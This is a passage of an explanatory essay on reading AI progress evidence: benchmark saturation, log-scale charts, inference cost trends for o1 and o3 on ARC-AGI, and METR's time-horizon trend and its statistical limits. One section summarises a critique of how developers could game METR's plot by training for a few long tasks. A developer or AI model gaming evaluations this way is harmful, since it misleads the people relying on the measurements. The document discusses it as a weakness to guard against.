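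By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. When the researchers used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ordering is therefore much more reliable than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are highly saturated.

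In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent association with saturation. In the raw data, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest trend that was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean less noise and so a lower value for the same gap. Adding questions still helps test designers, since a larger test can separate models that a smaller one can't.

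Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it, which makes sense because a model that really improves will approach the ceiling of a private test too. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as those with closed ones, such as multiple choice. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of similar age.

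The index uses the best score so far in place of a fixed ceiling, so five models clustered at 3% would get a high value, just like five clustered at 97%. A forecaster needs to look at the scores themselves to know which case applies.

### Has the test run out, or have the models stalled?

A curve can flatten near the top of a test whether the models are still improving steadily or have stopped improving. Forecasters need other evidence to tell which is happening, and the best is usually a harder test of the same skill.

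In programming, for example, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's first audit, which prompted the company to ask whether the limit was in the models or the data. On SWE-Bench Pro, the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty checks may have inflated that rise, but models that had stopped improving at programming would not have gained 57 points on a harder test.

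Correcting for the ceiling brings the rates of improvement on the two tests much closer together. In log-odds, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.35 units against a ceiling of 100%, but by 1.25 units against a ceiling of 83.6%. SWE-Bench Pro gained 2.6 units over eight months without any correction. Its monthly rate is more than five times that of Verified with the 100% ceiling, and about one and a half times with the 83.6% ceiling. These numbers are rough, because the later score of 97.0% shows that the lower ceiling wasn't firm, and a unit on one test may not equal a unit on the other. But a plausible change to one assumption, the ceiling, removes most of the apparent slowdown.

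In a real stall in AI capability, scores on several tests would stop rising at once, in the middle of the range, where a small gain in ability adds the most points. A pause on only one test could come from a gap in difficulty between its easy and hard tasks. Past forecasts help answer the separate question of whether AI capability as a whole will eventually follow an S-curve.

A score near the ceiling doesn't prove that models have mastered the skill, though Akhtar and colleagues point out that it can be a sign of real mastery if the test is good. Even then, the remaining errors may matter a lot in practice. A model that gets 95% of single steps right scores near the ceiling on a test of single steps, but it would complete a 50-step job only about 8% of the time.

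## What do logarithmic axes show, and what do they hide?

A logarithmic vertical axis makes very fast growth look moderate, while a logarithmic horizontal axis can make an improvement that took far more resources look as if it took only slightly more. Forecasters use both kinds of chart, sometimes for the same models.

### Log-y charts and errors in slope

Steady percentage growth forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic y-axis, so a slowdown is easy to spot as a bend. The chart is much worse at showing uncertainty. Suppose the axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000 and a forecaster estimates 1,000, with a plausible range of 500 to 2,000. The error bar fills only 10% of the chart's height, although the top of the range is four times the bottom. On a linear axis from 0 to 2,000, the same bar would fill 75%.

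Errors in slope also look small on a logarithmic axis, but they compound. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. If lines with these two slopes started at the same point on the chart above, they would be only 16% of the chart's height apart after two years. After another two years, the faster quantity would be 89 times the slower one. Even shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 6 raises two-year growth from 11-fold to 16-fold.

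The method used to fit the line can also change the result greatly. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls on two benchmarks, including the programming test Aider Polyglot. Three standard methods, which measure the gaps between the data points and the line vertically, at right angles to the line, or horizontally, give halving times on the Aider data of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, respectively. All three lines would look steep on a log-y chart, but the cost falls 31-fold a year on the first, 365-fold on the second and 3,200-fold on the third. The slope is especially hard to estimate because the Aider data cover a short period and lack many of the small, cheap models.

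A single slope can also hide a slowdown by averaging over it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. But the cost of each score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A forecaster who extended the initial rate for two years would expect a 5,600-fold fall. If the rate slowed steadily instead, the fall would be about 350-fold.

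### Log-x charts and the cost of each gain

On a log-x chart, a straight line has the equation

s = a + b log₁₀ C,

where s is the score, C is the cost or compute, a is the score when C is 1, and b is the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold. If a is 20 and b is 30, a score of 50% costs 10 units and a score of 80% costs 100. The first 30-point gain adds 9 units to the cost and the second adds 90, but the two look identical on the chart.

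In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a log-y chart makes exponential progress look less impressive than it is, while a log-x chart makes progress look more impressive because steady progress along the line requires exponentially rising costs.

His first example was the launch of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME against training compute and, separately, against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. OpenAI labelled both horizontal axes as logarithmic but put no numbers on them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's later reading of the charts, in which each axis covers roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about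 33% to 66% with more training compute. The worked example above is therefore close to o1's inference curve.

The missing numbers make these slopes weak evidence. Outsiders even had to infer what such an axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that total training compute would make little sense as the axis of OpenAI's training chart, because it would mean that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without finishing the basic stage of training.

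OpenAI did give numbers elsewhere on the page. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000. The last result used about a thousand times as many attempts as the first and was 19 points higher.

### The comparison with repeated sampling

Exponentially rising costs are typical of brute force, which repeats a basic approach until it works. To see how brute force looks on a log-x chart, Ord turned to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. They ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. This is practical only when wrong solutions are easy to detect, as they often are in programming. Most of the resulting curves looked nearly straight on a log-x chart between scores of about 20% and 80%, as o1's had.

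A simple calculation shows why. If a language model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The model will usually solve the problem once k is larger than about 1/p. Now suppose a quarter of a benchmark's problems have p between 1/10 and 1, a quarter between 1/100 and 1/10, a quarter between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and a quarter between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve roughly another quarter of the problems.

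| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The score rises by 21 to 24 points at each step until it nears the ceiling, although the language model never improves. Repetition alone can therefore produce a straight line on a log-x chart. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because OpenAI had taken a long time to develop it, but he thought the published data could not show how much better.

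### o3 on ARC-AGI

Ord's main example was the performance of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people but were very hard for earlier language models. In December 2024, the preview of o3 scored 75.7% at a low compute setting and 87.5% at a high one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The best o1 result on the chart was 32%. Many people took the gain as three months of progress, and ARC Prize called it a "step-function increase".

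On the chart, o3's points were much higher than o1's, but also much further to the right. Low-compute o3 used more than 10 times as much compute as low-compute o1, and high-compute o3 used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI and ARC Prize never tested the two systems at the same cost, so nobody could compare them directly. Ord put the cost of the high-compute run at about $3,000 per puzzle, which an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which added an unknown amount to its score.

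The two o3 runs are the clearest example of a gain that required far more compute. The model produced 6 answers per puzzle at the low setting and 1,024 at the high setting. The high setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

ARC Prize argued that o3's scores reflected more than extra compute, because no amount of it would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. The low-compute o3 result partly supports this view, since it was more than 40 points above o1's best, a large gain for the difference in compute. Ord also thought o3 was probably better than o1 at a given cost, but he objected to reading the size of the improvement off the chart.

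The o3 preview scored 87.5%, but OpenAI released a different version in April 2025. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, about 20 points above o1.

Even o3's positions on the cost axis were uncertain. OpenAI had not published a price for o3 when ARC Prize ran the test, so every cost was an estimate based on the number of tokens and another model's price. Willison recorded the first published cost, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at low compute. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of the much more expensive o1-pro, which raised the high-compute estimate from about $3,400 to as much as $30,000 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025, it switched again, to o3-pro's price.

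| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | High compute, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | up to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first two prices are the total cost of the public puzzles divided by the number of tokens. The token counts never changed (the high-compute run used about 57 million per puzzle), so the tenfold difference came entirely from the assumed price. ARC Prize's results table still mixes two of these estimates, listing the low-compute result on the public puzzles at $167 each, based on the March price, while the other rows use the December price.

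### How long did the thousandfold gap take to close?

Ord used past trends to forecast when o3's high score would become affordable. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year, and compute itself had become 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together, these trends lower costs about 4-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold cost gap takes ln 1,000 / ln 4 = 5.0 years to close, so Ord described o3's result as a glimpse of what would be possible at the same cost in 2030. He said the rates were uncertain, and his best guess was that AI would beat 88% at human cost in less than six years.

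The answer depends heavily on how fast the cost of a given capability falls. Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord estimated that it falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found for benchmark scores. Epoch AI gave the example of FrontierMath, where a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The tokens were more expensive in December, so the cost of that score fell about 3-fold in eight months.

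| Annual fall in cost | Basis | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap | Date, starting in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Ord's estimate from algorithms and hardware | 5.0 years | December 2029 |
| 5-fold to 10-fold | Epoch AI, February 2026 | 3.0 to 4.3 years | December 2027 to April 2029 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average rate | 2.7 years | August 2027 |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, initial rate | 1.6 years | July 2026 |

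The gap closed at around the earliest of these dates. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a "negligible cost per task". ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. If "negligible" means at most $5, the cost of matching o3's score fell at least 900-fold in about 19 months, a rate of 74-fold a year. Even if GPT-5.6 had cost $50 per puzzle, the cost would have fallen 17-fold a year.

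Ord was right that the o3 chart didn't allow a fair comparison, but progress was much faster than he forecast. The shape of o3's own curve helps to explain why. Near the top of the benchmark, spending 172 times as much raised the score by only 11.8 points. A new model that scored 11.8 points higher at the low setting would therefore match o3's high-setting score at 1/172 of the cost. Where a curve is nearly flat on a logarithmic x-axis, even a modest improvement in the model saves a great deal of compute.

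The cost was also easy to reduce quickly in this case. ARC Prize reported at the time that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on a different, private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, so high-compute o3 was never the cheapest conceivable way to get a high score. Developers also had another 19 months to train for a famous benchmark. Epoch AI warns that fast cost reductions may partly reflect small models that are trained to imitate larger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

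Roodman and Bye's figures have the same limitation, since they track the cheapest way to reach a benchmark score. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Roodman and Bye regard their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact.

Buyers may see much less of the saving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to track what AI companies charge for a given quality. That price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Removing benchmarks suspected of contamination changed the rate by 0.49 log points but hardly moved the ranking of the models. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Customers who keep moving to newer reasoning models may therefore save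 nothing, although those who want only last year's performance can look for the cheapest model that provides it.

### Does a larger bill mean worse value?

Falling costs and rising budgets have the same effect on a trend line. If scores follow the log-x equation with b at 30, a developer can gain 30 points either by making the model ten times more efficient and spending the same amount on the test, or by spending ten times as much to test the same model. A chart of scores against release dates doesn't show which of these happened, but only the efficiency gain leaves the cost of further progress unchanged.

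Ord argued in later essays that much of the recent improvement came from spending more each time a model runs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that this spending can rise for two reasons. One is that models now complete larger jobs, which would also take a person longer. The other is that they use more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same job.

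Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour task, and an AI system does the one-hour task for $10. If a newer system does the ten-hour task for $100, the AI cost has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the person's. If the newer system needs $800, its cost is much closer to the person's, which leaves less room to increase spending. Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show which kind of progress occurred.

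Ord replied that he thought Greenblatt was partly right but had not quite drawn the distinction in the right place. He cited METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For some models, this length at first rose as fast as the fifth power of compute, so doubling compute allowed tasks 32 times as long. This was even better than Greenblatt had assumed. But newer OpenAI models did not always beat older ones at the same budget, and the budget at which a model gave the best value could rise even when measured per hour of human work.

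Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when an evaluator stops a model early, not the best result possible at each budget (the *Pareto frontier*). A model given a large budget may leave part of the job until near the end, so stopping it early can make it look much worse than if it had worked to a small budget from the start. Ord conceded this point. Settling the disagreement would require new tests that give each model a small budget and help it get the best result within that budget.

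Greenblatt's defence doesn't apply to o3 on ARC-AGI, because the puzzles were the same size at both compute settings. By ARC Prize's latest estimates, o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person at the low setting and about 900 times as much at the high setting. The defence fits software agents better, since developers now test them on much longer jobs.

Ord still expects the cost of scaling to slow AI progress. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicted that the boost from adding compute would weaken by about half, and that progress would slow appreciably in 2027 or later. He added that a benchmark without a cost limit might not show the slowdown, because developers could keep spending more to get higher scores.

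### What a fair chart needs

Two models on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis can be compared directly only where their cost ranges overlap. If one model's results run from $0.10 to $1 per task and the other's from $10 to $100, comparing them at the same cost requires guessing how at least one curve would continue.

Each model also needs results at several effort levels, because one point cannot show the slope or where the score levels off. In the FrontierCode results for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest setting cost three times as much as the next one down and scored lower. The results would look quite different if Anthropic had published only one of them. When a model becomes cheaper by a constant factor, its curve shifts to the left, which in the middle of the range looks the same as a shift up. Ord considers a higher plateau or a steeper slope much better evidence of progress. *Inference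 Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares whole curves. It found that returns to inference compute level off, and that models trained with more compute score higher at every inference budget. Saving a factor of 10 in training compute required about 25 times as much inference compute.

The chart should also include two baselines, which Ord asks developers to publish. Repeated sampling from an older model shows how much brute force could achieve for the same money, and a human baseline shows whether the result is worth the price. His example of a good chart comes from METR researchers, who plotted the scores of models and human experts on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human curve was visibly steeper. Token counts would also be useful, since o3's estimated cost changed tenfold while its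 token count stayed the same.

After o3, ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and joins each model's points at different reasoning levels, which covers much of what Ord asked for. However, the notes limit the chart to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Sherwood News had found that high-compute o3 was missing under the same limit. Applied strictly, the limit would also exclude GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7%, which cost $26,000 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Readers would then not see the part of the curve where extra performance costs the most.

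## What does the time-horizon trend measure, and where does it become unreliable?

In its best-known chart, METR rates models in minutes and hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *50% time horizon*. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100%, a time horizon has no maximum, so the series can in principle continue as long as someone can build longer tasks and work out how long people need for them. By early 2026, METR was running short of such tasks.

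### From timed people to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of making it 30 times faster.

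Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

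METR fits one curve per model to these results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve as before, with the logarithm of human time used as a proxy for difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

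Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks and 2 of 10 attempts at four-hour tasks. The log-odds of success are +1.39 and −1.39, so a straight line through them crosses zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The model's horizon is therefore one hour, although it never attempted a one-hour task. If it passes 4 of the 10 long attempts instead of 2, the line becomes flatter and crosses zero at 128 minutes. Two more successes have more than doubled the horizon, but the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is still 15 minutes.

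METR's real fits use many more tasks, which dampens such swings, but the longest tasks still have much of their influence on the result. The last step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the *doubling time*, the number of months the frontier horizon takes to double.

### Whose hours are they?

The hours on METR's chart refer to how long the tasks take humans. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, and the time it takes does not affect its measured horizon.

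The human completion times also come from people new to the work. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take someone who knows the code about 3 to 12 minutes.

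At its 50% time horizon, a model can do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and users can't tell which are which from the tasks' length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how often all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the predicted success rate.

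The horizon depends even more on the type of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, METR found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it, and a horizon has little meaning without that relationship. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment. But models were improving at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so the finding implies a shorter horizon for messy work but gives no reason to expect a slower trend.

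A horizon may reflect the difficulty of longer tasks as well as a model's endurance, the time it can work before it goes wrong. Success could fall with length because mistakes pile up, as in the 50-step tasks described earlier, or because long tasks contain harder steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines whether horizon data can separate these explanations, and builds on a result from an anonymous paper written at the same time. If difficulty grows as a power of length, results from tasks of different lengths determine only the sum of two exponents, one for how the risk of failure changes during a task and one for how difficulty rises with length. Separating them takes experiments that vary the length of the same task or score each step. In the paper's own experiments on generated tasks, steps that a model could do became harder inside a longer task.

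### Seven months, then less than four

In the 2025 results, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, provided the trend held and carried over to real work.

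They also noticed that o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress had sped up. Later estimates also pointed to faster progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with 210 days historically. These single-year figures are much less certain than the long-run one because each is based on only a few models.

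METR released a second version of the task set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that on this set Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The last model on that version of the chart, in May 2026, was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR estimated at 16 hours or more.

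The record has gaps because METR tests only some releases. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has limited capacity and may skip releases.

### Too few long tasks

Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview.

These intervals are so wide because the test had few tasks that were too hard for the models. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that are clearly too long for it. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 were 16 hours or longer, and none was over 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data set a lower bound on its horizon but barely limit how high it could be. In April 2026, Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*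 that the chart might soon be obsolete.

In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR explained that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. As a first step, version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models (METR, 2026).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and that the longest measured time was 18.5 hours. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. METR pays $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and many attempts fail.

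Having few long tasks also makes the result easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025, noted that the first version had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most. One or two extra successes on those tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon. A developer could try to get them by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. The critique doesn't show that any developer did so.

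### How far do other methods move the results?

In March 2026, METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how its modelling choices affect the horizons. The note followed the discovery that a penalty mistakenly included in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

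Barry then tried other reasonable choices, paying most attention to Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the task set.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (corrected standard method) | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use other types of curve | Down to about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
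| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | About 8 hours (plausibly 5 to 12) |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its 50% horizon because it changes the slope of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit these failures only by sloping gently over its whole length. A gentle slope means higher predicted success on very long tasks and lower predicted success on moderately long ones. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon by three hours and almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

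The fall when Barry left out the public tasks could suggest that Opus 4.6 had trained on them, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours each, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Barry thought the successes were probably legitimate, because the model is good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. He thought the result mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter.

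Noise in the task lengths worried him more. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Random errors would cancel out in the middle of the range but not at the long end, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated by chance. Models that pass these tasks therefore look more capable than they are.

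Nearly all of the changes lower the horizon, but nearly all of the results stay within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry thought the choice of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of method.

#### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

The standard curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in October 2026. They fitted a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks.

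The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a 30-minute task in this set is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, so a small improvement can carry a model across the whole band. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart. (Whether any other scale does better is the subject of the next section.)

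The spline predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results, so a better curve can't make up for the lack of long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's original chart. The trend's overall shape is therefore a sound record of ability on these tasks, but the conversion into minutes is less reliable.

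#### Why the slope is steadier than the horizons

A month later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

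An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope, as a constant bias from selective reporting does. A factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the original pace.

One of the corrections, which accounts for failed human attempts, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as Barry's noise correction lowers them. METR averages only the successful attempts, and in the two groups of longer tasks in the original paper, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours, another finishes in 9, and a third gives up after 12, METR would record √(4 × 9) = 6 hours, although two of the three people needed longer.

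Errors that affect short and long tasks equally do not change the doubling time, but other errors can. ErnestScribbler argues that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who attempted which task, which is needed to test this.

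### The November 2026 update

METR extended the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended ones. The lengths of the longer tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both articles give the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven. Four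 months is close to the faster pace that Greenblatt estimated for 2025.

A rough check supports the new rate. The time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That 22-fold increase amounts to 4.4 doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months. At the original pace, the horizon would have reached only about 10 hours.

This calculation depends heavily on the estimated lengths of the longest tasks, and an error in those estimates changes the slope of the trend. If the new estimates are about as noisy as the old ones, Barry's correction for Opus 4.6 would also apply to GPT-6 Astra but not to o3. His central figure, a 30% reduction, would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.8 months to 4.3. A 60% reduction, the most he thought plausible, would lengthen it to 5.4. Progress would still be faster than in the original trend, but a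 forecaster would be unwise to rely on the difference between 3.6 months and, say, 4.5.

#### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested models on work where no program can check the answer. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, links this gap to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

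The philosophy result is the stronger of the two because it compares models with people directly. In the other task, the models produced no useful evaluations, but how bad that is depends partly on how often a human researcher's first proposal would satisfy the same reviewers. It is also hard to infer a rate of improvement from a score of zero, or from any score near the floor. Even so, a horizon of a working week clearly doesn't mean that a model can take over a week of a researcher's job. Designing an evaluation is ordinary work at METR, and the main chart leaves out that kind of work.

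### One trend or several?

METR's trend line now runs from seconds to a working week, and no single group of tasks covers that range. METR places the oldest models using single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, models from GPT-4 onwards using tasks of a minute to several hours, and the newest models using long tasks whose durations are estimated. Each time the set of tasks changes, METR has to assume that an hour on the new tasks means the same as an hour on the old ones.

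The move to version 1.1 changed the estimates for some individual models substantially. METR's time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4. METR attributes such changes mostly to the different tasks and random variation between runs, and less to new testing software.

METR found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, on both versions. Both trend lines used the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR had not retested any models from before 2023. Those points are at the far end of the line, where they have the most influence on its slope, so the two versions were bound to agree fairly well. Better evidence for the long-run trend comes from the 2025 paper, in which Kwa and colleagues left out the single-step tasks and fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025. When they extended it backwards, it agreed with the trend since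 2019.

METR also tried a different set of tasks, the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Growth was again exponential, but the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may come from the time estimates for fixing the bugs, which are for an engineer who already knows the code and may be too short for the easier bugs. Exponential growth has therefore been more consistent across task sets than any particular doubling time.

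The cleanest way to join two task sets is to run the same models on both, but this works only for models of similar strength. Under the standard curve with α = 1, GPT-4, which has a four-minute horizon, would succeed on a 40-hour task 0.2% of the time. It would fail nearly all the long tasks in the new set, while GPT-6 Astra would pass nearly all the short tasks in the old one. METR can compare the two models only through a series of models of intermediate strength, and each comparison adds error.

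## Is there a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability?

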